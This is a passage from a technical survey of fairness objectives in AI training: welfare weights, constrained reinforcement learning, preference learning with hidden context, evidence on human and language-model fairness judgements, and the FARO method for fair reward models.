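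Saez and Stantcheva prove that fixed weights on people's utilities can reproduce any of their local optima. But they add that nobody can specify those weights without first solving for the optimum, and that the weights generally have to change with the environment. The tutor's weights have the same limitation. Saez and Stantcheva also acknowledge that their approach cannot determine which of two local optima is better, because it has no overall objective for comparing them.

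### When weights go round in circles

Sher (2024), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, argues that local judgements about policies can imply global judgements that contradict each other, which is worse than implying none. Local judgements have global implications because if every small step along a path of policies is an improvement, the end of the path should be better than the beginning.

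In one example, Sher uses weights that rise with the tax a person pays, as a libertarian might propose, and divides a population into a north and a south. Under the policy North Pays, each northerner pays a lump sum, while southerners face a tax rate of 100%, earn nothing and pay nothing. South Pays reverses the roles. Both policies raise the same revenue, and Sher sets the amounts so that each person is as well off under one policy as under the other.

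Adding a small transfer from north to south makes North Pays worse, because northerners pay more tax under that policy and have the larger weights, and it makes South Pays better. Everyone is still indifferent between the two policies with the transfer. The ranking is therefore cyclic. South Pays is worse than South Pays with the transfer, which is as good as North Pays with the transfer. North Pays with the transfer is worse than North Pays, which is as good as South Pays.

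Sher's theorem applies to a model where a person's weight depends only on their own consumption, income and characteristics. In this model, weights avoid such cycles exactly when each person's weight stays the same whenever their utility does. These weights always come from a sum of the form $\sum_i F_i(U_i)$, where $U_i$ is a person's utility and the function $F_i$ may depend on their characteristics. All other weights produce a cycle among four policies that raise equal revenue. Fixed type weights meet the condition, and so do type weights multiplied by a number that falls as a person's own utility rises. Weights based on taxes paid fail it, as do weights that depend on whether someone's consumption is below a poverty line.

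The equal-opportunity weights lie outside the theorem because they depend on other people's outcomes. They can still produce a cycle if there are three types. Suppose that the types are equally large and that everyone in a type has the same outcome:

| Policy | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average | Types with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | 8 | 8 | 6.0 | 1 |
| L | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5.7 | 1 |
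| M | 3 | 6 | 20 | 9.7 | 1 and 2 |
| N | 2 | 8 | 20 | 10.0 | 1 and 2 |

Moving from K to L is an improvement because type 1 gains a point and no other type counts. L and M are equally good because they differ only for type 3, which has no weight. Moving from M to N is an improvement because type 2 gains two points and type 1 loses one. N and K are equally good because they also differ only for type 3, and this completes a cycle. With only two equally large types, as in the American calculation, the rule favours whichever type is behind and no cycle arises.

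Type weights derived from the minimum of type means also depend on other people's outcomes, but they can't produce a cycle because the objective ranks every policy by a single number (2 for K, 3 for L, 3 for M and 2 for N). Moving from M to N lowers that number, so weights derived from the objective would rule out that move. Avoiding cycles is the practical reason to state an objective first, even for a developer who intends to train only on weights.

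Training a language model takes thousands of small steps, and a developer who recalculated inconsistent local weights along the way could approve every step and make no progress. A defender could reply that local weights were never meant for comparing distant policies, which may be reasonable for a finance ministry considering one reform.

Some principles cannot be expressed as weights. With positive weights, a change that benefits everyone always counts as an improvement, so Sher concludes that they cannot implement an objective that sometimes ranks such a change as worse. Strict equality between types is one such objective, since it ranks returns of 3 and 3 above returns of 5 and 9. The same is true of the libertarian view that taxation violates people's rights regardless of its effect on their welfare.

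### Floors, gaps and multipliers

Instead of maximising a fairness objective, a developer can maximise average reward subject to a limit, such as a minimum return $c$ for every type. The usual method gives each limit a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda_t$, which is an extra weight that training adjusts as it goes:

$$R(\pi)+\sum_t\lambda_t\big(J_t(\pi)-c\big),\qquad \lambda_t\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda_t-\eta\,(J_t(\pi)-c)\}.$$

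$R$ is the average reward and $\eta$ is a small step size. A type's multiplier grows while the type is below its floor and shrinks towards zero while the type is above it.

For the earlier goal of maximising type 1's gain while giving type 2 at least 5 points, the multiplier settles at 1.11 with the 80% reference model and $\beta=1$. Lowering the 5-point floor slightly would therefore raise the best achievable score by 1.11 times the reduction. The weights of 0.413 and 0.587 are also multipliers, for the problem of choosing the highest floor that both types can meet, after allowing for the penalty.

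Without the penalty, the multiplier in this example would be 1. Both styles would then score 12, so the reward would not favor the right mixture over any other. The same thing happens in the network experiment by Eaton and colleagues. Ignoring travel time, the right multipliers for the groups that earn 0.1 and 0.2 per step are 2 and 0.5, which raise the value of their nodes to 0.3, the same as the third group's. An agent trained on those values gains nothing by visiting one group rather than another, so the method has to output a mixture of policies. Each increase of 0.01 in the floor lowers total reward by 0.025, until all groups earn about 0.055.

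A limit on the gap between types takes weight from the type that is ahead, whereas a floor can only add weight to a type. If type 1 could gain 10 points without making anyone worse off and type 2 could gain at most 4, equality would require a multiplier large enough to cancel type 1's weight, and the tutor would have to withhold 6 points of help from type 1.

*Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) mainly requires groups to have equal average returns, and extends the technique to other average outcomes, including true positive rates. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a separate policy for each group, one at a time, while holding the other groups' returns fixed. This turns the constraint on the gap between groups into an ordinary limit on one group's return, but it may miss the best overall solution. For example, if two groups both have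 returns of 3 and no gap is allowed, neither can improve alone, even if both could reach 10 together.

Decisions can also change who is qualified later, as when a loan affects a borrower's credit score. Deng, Sun and colleagues therefore maximise reward over the whole process while requiring equal true positive rates at every step (*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, 2022). Their algorithm estimates how each group responds to decisions and allows a small violation of the fairness constraint, which shrinks as data accumulate. The policy uses only applicants' observable features, but the training data must record who was qualified. The resulting problem is generally hard to solve exactly, and their guarantees cover only small, discrete settings.

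### Learning a correction to the reward

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) changes the reward until an unmodified training algorithm gives a fair result. A bisimulation metric measures how differently two situations behave by adding the difference in their immediate rewards to the discounted distance between the situations they lead to. If the distance between two people in different groups is zero, their expected returns must be equal.

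The method adds to the original reward a learned correction that can depend on a person's group. It runs the current policy, pairs people at the same quantile of different groups, adjusts the correction to shrink the difference between their rewards, and trains the policy again. The pairing resembles Roemer's comparison of people at the same rank, except that the method ranks them by features such as credit scores. A fuller version also changes what the policy observes, for instance by raising the credit scores that a bank sees.

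The table compares the reward-only version with unmodified PPO and a version of PPO that uses Lagrange multipliers. The simulations model a bank, whose return is its profit, and a college, whose return reflects how accurately it admits students who will succeed.

| Simulation | Method | Return | True positive rate, advantaged | True positive rate, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | PPO | 3,869 | 95% | 42% |
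| Lending | PPO with multipliers | 3,440 | 94% | 72% |
| Lending | PPO with corrected reward | 3,568 | 100% | 100% |
| Admissions | PPO | 194 | 100% | 22% |
| Admissions | PPO with multipliers | 152 | 85% | 79% |
| Admissions | PPO with corrected reward | 191 | 100% | 100% |

The corrected reward beat the multipliers on every measure, and the fuller version did about equally well. Another recent method, ELBERT-PO, matched it in lending. Approving every applicant would also produce true positive rates of 100%, so the rates alone are not evidence that the bank got better at recognising good borrowers.

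The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Its guarantee covers only corrected rewards, which can be made equal without changing how anyone is treated. If the tutor always used style A, adding 8 points to type 2's reward in every lesson would close the gap in corrected rewards but give the tutor no reason to change its style. In the lending simulation, the return is what the bank earns from a group rather than how well the group does. A developer who wanted equal opportunity would have to check the uncorrected outcomes of the people affected.

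### Asking for a proportion

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2021) observe in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* that methods for controlling individual texts fail to control collective statistics. For example, a method that pushes each text to be positive will make all of them positive, so it cannot produce a collection in which only half are. Khalifa and colleagues let a developer set requirements on individual texts, on the collection, or both, and look for the distribution that meets them while staying as close as possible to the original model in KL divergence.

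There is only one such distribution. For a single requirement on the average of some feature $\phi(y)$, it is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda\phi(y)},$$

where the number $\lambda$ is whatever makes the average come out right. The formula gives each text a relative score but is not itself a model that can write, so they then train a language model to approximate it.

If the tutor must use style A in half of its classes and the reference model uses it in 80%, $\lambda$ is −1.39. This gives style B the same lead as the weighted reward did, but without any type weights. If the reference model already splits evenly, $\lambda$ is zero. A developer can therefore apply a requirement stated as a proportion to a new reference model, as long as they solve for $\lambda$ again.

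However, the developer has to know the right proportion in advance, and half is right here only because the two styles mirror each other. If style B raised type 1's results by 3 points instead of 2, the types would be equal when the tutor used A in about 47% of classes. It would be safer to use each type's predicted gain as the feature and set a requirement on its average, but this needs a separate prediction for every type.

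## Collecting the data the objective needs

An ordinary comparison dataset contains prompts, pairs of responses and people's choices between them. It does not record what happened to the people who received the responses, or which types they belonged to. A developer needs both for every objective in the previous sections, and more for some of them.

| Objective | Data it requires beyond ordinary comparisons |
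|---|---|
| Average outcome with fixed type weights | The type of each person affected, and each response's average outcome for each type |
| Minimum of type means | The same, on a scale that is comparable between types |
| Mean of rank minima | Comparable outcomes for many individuals of each type, so that the developer can sort them into ranks |
| An objective learned from people's judgements | Outcomes as above, and judges' choices between whole distributions or policies |

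The type labels must describe the people a response affects. In the PRISM dataset, people rated answers to their own questions, so their recorded backgrounds can provide these labels. But if an annotator whose parents have degrees judges an explanation written for a child whose parents left school early, the label should describe the child.

Preferences can't replace outcome data, even with the right labels. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a developer who fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each type could not tell which type was worse off. Exam results don't have this problem because everyone is scored on the same scale.

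The developer should also collect outcomes from students who were randomly assigned to each response. Otherwise, if teachers have mostly used style A with strong classes, their records will make A look better than it is. With the 15-point spread assumed earlier, it takes 225 students to estimate one type's average gain under one style with a standard error of one point, so two types and two styles take 900. To compute the mean of rank minima, the developer must keep each student's result, not just the averages. One exam taken on a bad day would lower a student's rank, so an average over several exams is a better measure.

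### Comparing whole policies

Outcome data don't determine how to combine the types' outcomes into one objective. A developer may want to learn this from people's judgements, but can't do so from comparisons of single responses.

Consider a judge who is indifferent between "always A" and "always B", and who prefers the coin toss to either of them 90% of the time. If A and B have average scores $a$ and $b$, the coin toss scores $(a+b)/2$. Its lead over A is $(b-a)/2$ and its lead over B is $(a-b)/2$. These leads cancel out, so a Bradley-Terry model always predicts

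$$P(\text{toss}\succ A)+P(\text{toss}\succ B)=\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{b-a}{2}\right)+\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{a-b}{2}\right)=1.$$

The judge's two probabilities add up to 1.8. However much data the model has, it can do no better than score A and B equally and predict 50% for every comparison. If the dataset only compares A with B, the developer will not notice a problem, because a prediction of 50% fits perfectly. A utilitarian judge would give the same answers, since both styles produce 12 points in total.

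Choices between whole distributions are more informative. Two earlier examples are enough to separate four objectives. The first is between society X, where both types have outcomes of 0 and 10, and society Y, where type A has 0 and 0 and type B has 10 and 10. The second is between policy P, which gives type 1 outcomes of 0 and 10 and type 2 outcomes of 5 and 5, and policy Q, which gives both types 3 and 5.

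| Judge's objective | X or Y | P or Q |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of outcomes | Tie | P |
| Lowest outcome | Tie | Q |
| Minimum of type means | X | P |
| Mean of rank minima | X | Q |

Neither question involves a lottery, so a dislike of deciding by coin toss would not affect the answers. However, the judges must see which outcomes belong to which type.

### Learning a welfare function from choices

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study how to infer a policy maker's principle from past decisions, such as those of American health officials during the Covid-19 pandemic. Each option comes with a list of positive utilities, $u_1,\dots,u_d$, one for each of $d$ individuals. They assume that the policy maker ranks options by a weighted power mean,

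$$M(u;w,p)=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where the weights add up to one. This is the earlier formula for combining rank minima, with $p$ in place of $\rho$ and a weight for each individual. As before, lower values favour the worse off. As $p$ approaches zero, the formula becomes a weighted form of Nash welfare.

A few choices can narrow down $p$. With equal weights, the utilities (1, 9) are exactly as good as (4, 4) when $p=0.5$ and (3, 3) when $p=0$. The power mean of an unequal list rises with $p$, so a policy maker who chooses (4, 4) over (1, 9), but (1, 9) over (3, 3), must have a $p$ between 0 and 0.5.

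Pardeshi and colleagues calculate how many comparisons a learner needs, with $d$ individuals, to predict new choices almost as well as the best power mean could. The number grows as $\log d$ if the learner knows the weights and as $d\log d$ if it must also learn them. If the policy maker instead gives each option a numerical welfare score, the number needed does not depend on $d$ when the learner knows the weights, but still grows as $d\log d$ when it doesn't. Going from four individuals to 1,152, the number of types in the Swedish income study, would require less than four times as many comparisons with known weights and about 1,300 times as many with unknown ones.

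These bounds are more useful for showing how data requirements grow than for estimating how many comparisons to collect. With four individuals and known weights, the proven inequality would require about 2.4 million comparisons to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate within ten percentage points of the best possible. The guarantee has to hold for any distribution of options, including very unhelpful ones.

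Real judges also make mistakes. If a share $e$ of answers is wrong at random, the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is about 1.6 when 10% are wrong and 25 when 40% are. In a second noise model, judges err more often when two options $u$ and $v$ have close scores. The odds of choosing $u$ over $v$ are $(M(u)/M(v))^{\tau}$, and the learner estimates $\tau$ from the data. If $u$ scores twice as high as $v$, the judge picks $u$ two thirds of the time when $\tau=1$ and eight ninths of the time when $\tau=3$.

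Their experiment used data from an American nonprofit that sends donated food to hundreds of organisations. Earlier researchers had learned how 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipients, valued each possible destination, based on features such as travel time and local poverty. Pardeshi and colleagues then chose a value of $p$ and a set of weights, simulated the resulting welfare judgements with added noise, and tried to recover both. They searched over a grid of values for $p$ and fitted the weights at each one. With more data and less noise, the learned weights approached the true ones. Negative values of $p$ were harder to learn from comparisons, probably because changing them affects the predictions less. The utilities were realistic but the welfare judgements were simulated, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover a power mean but can't show whether the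 nonprofit's staff use one.

The method cannot learn equal opportunity from individuals' utilities. With equal weights, a power mean is anonymous, so it gives X and Y the same value. With unequal weights, it favours particular individuals. The simplest remedy is to use type returns as the entries in the list. X then becomes (5, 5) and Y becomes (0, 10). With equal weights and $p=0.5$, X scores 5 and Y scores 2.5. The theorems still apply if the returns are positive, and $d$ falls from the number of people to the number of types.

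For Roemer's objective, the developer could enter the worst-off type's outcome at each rank. The method would then learn how much extra weight the judge gives to the lower ranks. This assumes that the judge cares only about the worst-off type at each rank. To test that assumption, the developer would need a second exponent for combining the types within a rank, and the theorems do not cover such a nested formula.

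The zero point of the outcome scale can also affect the learned exponent. When $p=0$, (1, 9) scores 3 and is worse than (4, 4), which scores 4. If everyone's outcome is 10 points higher, the lists become (11, 19) and (14, 14), and the first is better because it scores about 14.5 and the second scores 14. A developer who records students' final marks could therefore learn a different exponent from one who records their gains, even from the same choices. The choices must also come from people who knew the types, because a policy maker who saw only totals cannot have revealed a view about the gap between children of graduates and other children.

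### When the data omit who is choosing

Without type labels, training still combines the types' preferences, but by a rule that nobody chose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in essentially the same way.

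In their example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions, and the developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of welfare each from reading something irrelevant, while the other 20% gain 10 points each. Showing the information raises average welfare by 1.2 points, but four out of five users vote against it, so the reward model scores showing it below leaving it out.

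More comparisons would not solve the problem. If the low-income students gained only 1 point each, showing the information would lower average welfare by 0.6 points, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which response has the higher expected utility when context is hidden. Recording users' incomes would show who wants the information, but not how much they benefit from it.

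A Borda count also depends on which other responses the dataset includes. Suppose 60% of students rank four responses A, B, C, D, and the rest rank them B, C, D, A. In a dataset with only A and B, A wins. With all four, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 80%, so B gets the higher score. The majority could restore A's lead by falsely reporting the ranking A, D, C, B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

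If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the learned ranking still generally matches expected utility. Parental education is unlikely to have such a uniform effect, because it affects some answers, such as advice on student loans, much more than others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect the problem. Their reward models predict a range of possible scores for each response, and a wide range suggests that something relevant is missing. They tested this on a dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the researchers trained on each half separately, but only 53% when they combined the halves without labeling them.

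Scoring responses near the bottom of their range can also reduce harm. With this scoring, a reward model trained with another version of the method preferred the harmful answer for 13% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. The scoring resembles a maximin rule, but it applies to one response at a time, so it would still give the coin toss no advantage. A wide range of scores also doesn't show which type is losing out.

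### How people judge luck and effort

A developer who collects judgements about distributions also has to decide whose judgements to collect. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 65,000 people in 60 countries how to divide a real $6 bonus between two workers, one of whom started with all of it. Some participants learned that the bonus had gone to a random worker, and others that it had gone to the more productive one. They could leave the bonus as it was, split it $4.50 to $1.50, or give each worker $3.

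Inequality figures in Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* imply that participants left an average gap of about $2.20 when luck decided the bonus and $4.07 when productivity did. For a third group, luck also decided the bonus, but half of any money they took from the winner was lost in the transfer. This loss raised inequality by only 14%. About half of participants were meritocrats, who accepted inequality from productivity but not from luck. Around 30% were egalitarians, who equalised in both cases, and just under 20% were libertarians, who accepted inequality in both.

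The shares vary by region. Meritocrats make up more than 60% in Northern Europe and North America, while egalitarians exceed 45% in some African and Latin American countries. In China and parts of East Asia, 35–40% of people accept inequality due to luck. Almås, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, associates the meritocratic view with democracies that are richer, more equal and more individualistic. A developer who hires only Western annotators would therefore collect an unusually meritocratic dataset.

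Pooling the judges' answers hides such disagreement. If a pool with the global shares of each view had to either equalise a bonus or leave it alone, about 80% would equalise a lucky bonus and 70% would leave an earned one alone. A reward model trained on these choices would favour the meritocratic answer in both cases, even though half the pool holds other views. To separate the views, the developer should ask each judge about both cases and record which answers came from the same judge.

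A random bonus is a much simpler form of luck than an unequal start in life. In *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022), Preuss, Reyes and colleagues asked 1,170 Americans to redistribute earnings between pairs of workers who had competed for a prize. In one condition, a coin flip sometimes decided the winner. In the other, the researchers multiplied each worker's task count by a random number, which gave some workers an advantage. Participants moved 27.6% of earnings from winner to loser in the coin-flip condition and 23.3% in the multiplier condition.

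The difference arose partly because people underestimate the effect of small advantages. Many contests are close, so a small advantage can decide many of them. If an advantage raises a worker's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, a third of that worker's wins are against somebody who completed more tasks. Participants instead redistributed roughly in proportion to the size of the advantage. When the researchers told them how likely the better performer was to have won, the difference between the conditions narrowed. A questionnaire about equal opportunity should therefore describe the circumstances and show how much they changed each type's results.

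Some judges may also reject Roemer's view of effort. Preuss and colleagues describe an experiment by the economist Peter Andre in which workers randomly assigned a higher rate of pay did much more work. The judges rewarded the extra work without adjusting for the pay that encouraged it. Andre found similarly "shallow" judgements of merit in response to stories about people whose choices had been shaped by racism or poverty. These judges reward absolute effort, as Brian Barry proposed, whereas Roemer would compare workers only with others on the same rate. A reward model trained on their answers would learn Barry's principle even if its developer wanted Roemer's.

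Other evidence is more favourable to equality of opportunity. In *Preferences for redistributive justice* (Chanel, Luchini and colleagues, 2025), participants voted on redistribution from winners to losers. The most common view was that society should compensate people for their social circumstances and unavoidable bad luck, but not for low effort or gambles they chose to take. Participants with bad outcomes were more likely to vote in their own interest, which is a reason to use judges with no stake in the result. Seeing the distribution of earnings, or a petition for equality of opportunity, increased support for redistribution.

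The judges' social position also matters. Preuss, Reyes and Somerville (2026) found in *Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?* that MBA students accept more inequality than the average American, whether it comes from luck or merit.

### Language models as judges

Language models can produce judgements far more cheaply than people can, but their judgements about distribution depend heavily on the task. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah found that several leading models, when told to be fair, tended to raise collective welfare instead of distributing benefits equally.

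Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in dictator-style games, where one party decides how to divide a sum. Most models preferred equal splits and were more averse to inequality than people usually are in experiments. Reframing the prompt changed these preferences. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) found that models put more weight on efficiency and less on equality when they had to answer briefly. A developer who shortens the judge's answers to save money could therefore accidentally change the principle in the training data.

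*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 150 people on identical questions. In each scenario, four pirates divided ten items of treasure, and the participant judged one pirate's share. The models' answers matched those of individual people 55–67% of the time. The most recent model, GPT-5.6-Terra, matched 61% of the time, less often than the small model Phi-4-14B. Agreement was highest when a share was very large or very small. The models were also stricter than people and more strongly preferred envy-free divisions, in which nobody would rather have someone else's share.

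Training two of the models on the human answers mostly taught them to give the most common answer. If three people in four accept a share, a model that always accepts it matches 75% of the answers but never gives the fourth person's answer. Judgements generated by such a model would leave out the disagreements a developer might want to study.

Han and colleagues did not test merit or need. A later experiment asked ChatGPT-4.1 and 300 Americans to redistribute money between workers paid by luck or by merit (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), but it focused on whether people would pay to check and change the decisions. *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) reports that they were no more likely to overrule the model than to overrule another person. A follow-up registered in August 2026 gives 300 people and 300 AI judges one luck case and one merit case each, which allows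 a direct comparison of their principles. Until those results are available, developers have little reason to assume that a model's judgements about luck and effort match people's.

### Missing labels and privacy

Users may not want to tell a chatbot about their parents' education, and guessing it can hide the inequality the developer wants to measure. Suppose 900 students of type 1 gain 10 points each on average and 100 students of type 2 gain 2. A classifier guesses the type correctly for 80% of each group. It labels 260 students as type 2, but 180 of them are type 1. The average gain of the students labeled type 2 is therefore 7.5 points instead of 2, and the measured gap between the types shrinks from 8 points to 2.2.

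The developer can correct for this by asking a sample of students for their true types, which reveals the classifier's error rates. With those rates, the two apparent averages give two equations that can be solved for the two true averages. But this only works if the errors are unrelated to the outcomes. A classifier that guessed parental education from the quality of students' writing would tend to label weak writers of both types as type 2, and could exaggerate the gap instead of hiding it.

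Refusals also leave a type's true average uncertain. If 100 students who say they are type 2 average 60 on an exam marked out of 100, and another 25 of that type refuse to say, the type's true average could be anywhere from 48 to 68. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the people who refused, such as that they resemble those who answered.

A survey technique called randomised response can give students some privacy. Each student privately tosses two coins and reports the wrong type if both land heads. No single answer proves a student's type, but the developer still knows the error rate, which is about a quarter. With two equally large types, the apparent gap is half the true one, so the same precision requires about four times as many students. Random mistakes increase the number of comparisons in Pardeshi and colleagues' bound by the same factor, $1/(1-2e)^2$.

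Schools could also keep the labels and send the developer only the average for each type. They would need a minimum group size, because if a class has only one student of a type, the average is that student's result. Some policies don't need the labels after training, as with the health ministry's budget, so a developer can sometimes delete them once the policy is fixed.

### Too few people in each type

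The downward bias that noise causes in the minimum of type means is sizeable even with 100 people in each type. Suppose four types all have a true exam pass rate of 0.5, and the developer observes 100 students of each. Each estimated pass rate has a standard error of 0.05, and the lowest of the four is on average 1.03 standard errors below the truth, at about 0.45. The error grows with the number of types:

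| Number of types, with 100 students in each | Average of the lowest estimate (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.37 |

The mean of rank minima has at least as large an error in this situation. The minimum at each rank can come from a different unlucky type, so the mean is never higher than the lowest estimated type return.

The bias is largest when the types have equal pass rates, so it can change which policy scores higher. Suppose a second policy gives three types pass rates of 0.8 and the fourth 0.46. The fourth type is so far behind that its estimate is almost always the lowest, so the lowest estimate averages 0.46. This policy therefore scores higher on average than the equal policy above, even though its worst-off type has a lower pass rate.

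Quadrupling the number of students halves the bias. A method that needs no additional students is to split the sample, use one half to find the type with the lowest estimate, and use the other half to estimate that type's pass rate. In the example with four equal types, this gives 0.5 on average. When the types differ, it can instead overestimate the lowest pass rate, because the type that looked worst in the first half may not be the worst off.

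Merging types also reduces the bias. With two types of 200 students instead of four types of 100, the lowest estimate averages 0.48. However, merging a type with a pass rate of 0.4 and an equally large one with a pass rate of 0.6 produces a group with a pass rate of 0.5, which hides the first type's disadvantage.

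## Training and auditing a reward model for group fairness

Besides measuring outcomes, a developer can use group labels to check how well a reward model predicts each group's preferences and to correct the model during training. Most published methods use labels this way, which makes them methods for equal treatment. A developer who wants the AI system to pursue equal opportunity must also audit what happens to people once the system is in use.

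### Three constraints on predicted preferences

Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO), by Choi and colleagues, adds a fairness constraint to ordinary reward-model training. Each comparison is also labeled with a sensitive attribute, such as gender, that should not affect the model's predictions, and an unrestricted attribute, such as age, that may affect them. The labels can describe the user or the people a prompt is about.

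Write $q$ for the probability that the reward model gives to the choice a person actually made, $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The model ranks a pair correctly if $q$ is above 0.5. A developer chooses one of three constraints, each with a small tolerance:

- Demographic parity requires the average $q$ to be the same in every group.
- Equalized odds requires the average $q$ to be the same in every group among the pairs the model ranks correctly, and also among the pairs it ranks wrongly.
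- Counterfactual fairness requires the average $q$ to be the same in every group among people who share the unrestricted attribute.

FARO uses these names in nonstandard ways. Its demographic parity constraint is a soft version of equal accuracy because $q$ measures confidence in the right answer, while demographic parity normally ignores whether a prediction is right. Its version of counterfactual fairness compares different people of, say, the same age. The usual definition requires that a decision stay the same if the same person belonged to another group.

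Equalized odds differs most from its usual meaning. It normally compares people with the same true label, such as qualified applicants, but in preference data the true label is always "the person preferred $y_w$", so there is only one class. Choi and colleagues instead condition on whether the model ranked the pair correctly. Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of group A's pairs correctly and 60% of group B's. If in both groups its average $q$ is 0.8 when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong, it satisfies this version of equalized odds despite the 30-point gap in accuracy.

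### How FARO trains the reward model

FARO uses Lagrange multipliers, like the methods for floors and gaps described earlier, but applies them to the reward model instead of the policy. The objective is

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; L(\phi)+\lambda^{\top}C(\phi),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $L$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, $C$ lists the amount by which the model exceeds each tolerance, and $\lambda$ holds a multiplier for each constraint. An inner loop fits the reward model while the multipliers stay fixed, and an outer loop then updates the multipliers as in those methods. The final model averages the parameters from all the outer rounds.

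FARO picks one group as an anchor and compares every other group with it, because comparing every pair would be slow when there are many. Three genders and three employment statuses make nine groups, which require eight comparisons with the anchor instead of 36 between pairs. If each group is within 0.02 of the anchor, any two are within 0.04 of each other. The developer can set a tighter tolerance for a vulnerable group. A large group makes the best anchor because its average is less noisy, and noise in the anchor's average affects every comparison.

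Choi and colleagues also derive a certificate that bounds how far the trained model can exceed its tolerances. With probability $1-\delta$, the excess is at most the sum of three terms. The first, $\rho$, is the error left by the inner loop. The second is roughly proportional to $R/\sqrt{T}$, where $R$ is a cap on the multipliers and $T$ is the number of outer rounds. The third is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons from the smallest group. More computation shrinks the first two terms, but only more data from the smallest group shrinks the third. At 95% confidence, ignoring constants, the third term is about 0.17 for 100 comparisons and 0.017 for 10,000.

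The proof assumes convexity, which ensures that averaging the parameters of several models does not increase a violation. Neural networks are not generally convex in their parameters, so for a language model the certificate can guide which data to collect but is not a guarantee.

### What the benchmarks measured

The first test used American census data on employment. With the parity constraint, the parity gap fell from 0.037 (± 0.026) to 0.007 (± 0.005), and accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.9%. A rival method that adjusted the predictions after training reduced the gap only to 0.026. Training for parity barely changed the equalized-odds gap, which went from 0.112 to 0.111.

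Choi and colleagues then trained reward models on PRISM, starting from three small language models. They tested the reward models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In its ambiguous questions, the right answer is that there isn't enough information, and a bias score of zero means wrong answers do not lean towards stereotypes. They also measured the toxicity of answers to prompts that mention many identities. The toxicity ratio is the average toxicity of the answers a reward model selects divided by that of answers sampled directly.

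| Language model | Measure | Original | Parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Bias on ambiguous questions | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | Bias on ambiguous questions | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Bias on ambiguous questions | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Toxicity ratio | 0.712 | 0.462 | 0.193 | 0.356 |
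| Phi-3-Mini | Toxicity ratio | 1.007 | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.995 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Toxicity ratio | 0.945 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.935 |

Every constrained model improved on the original by both measures. With the parity constraint, Gemma's accuracy on the ambiguous questions barely changed (from 63.9% to 63.2%), so it made about as many mistakes, but fewer of them were stereotyped.

It is less clear that the constraints caused the improvement. The baseline is the original language model, not a reward model trained on PRISM without constraints, so some of the benefit may come from PRISM itself. Average toxicity also doesn't measure inequality, because it can fall while answers about one group remain much worse than those about others.

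None of the results in the table involved reinforcement learning. For BBQ, the reward model scored the options, and the highest-scoring option counted as the answer. For toxicity, the language model generated ten answers and the reward model picked one. Choi and colleagues also plot a trade-off between accuracy and fairness for different values of $\beta$, but do not describe a reinforcement-learning run.

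Even if the constraints work as intended, they equalise how well the reward model predicts each type's preferences, not the outcomes each type gets. FARO calculates them on a fixed set of comparisons, so their values do not depend on what the policy does. A reward model for the tutor could satisfy all three constraints even if the tutor used style A in every class, where type 1 gains 10 points and type 2 gains 2.

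### Whether a fair reward produces a fair policy

Choi and colleagues present a theorem that a policy trained with a FARO reward is at least as fair, apart from a small slack, as one trained with an unconstrained reward, if both start from the same reference model and use the same $\beta$.

The proof in their appendix starts from the formula for the best policy under the penalty, in which the more one response leads another in reward, the more it leads in probability. They conclude that a reward with a smaller gap between groups produces a policy with a smaller gap. They give no argument for that step, and it does not follow, because the formula compares two responses to the same prompt, while a fairness gap compares prompts from different groups.

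A constant reward satisfies all the constraints, because if every response scores 5, $q$ is 0.5 for every pair and the averages are equal in every group. But it also multiplies every response's probability by the same number, so training returns the reference model with all its biases, even if an unconstrained reward would have removed most of them.

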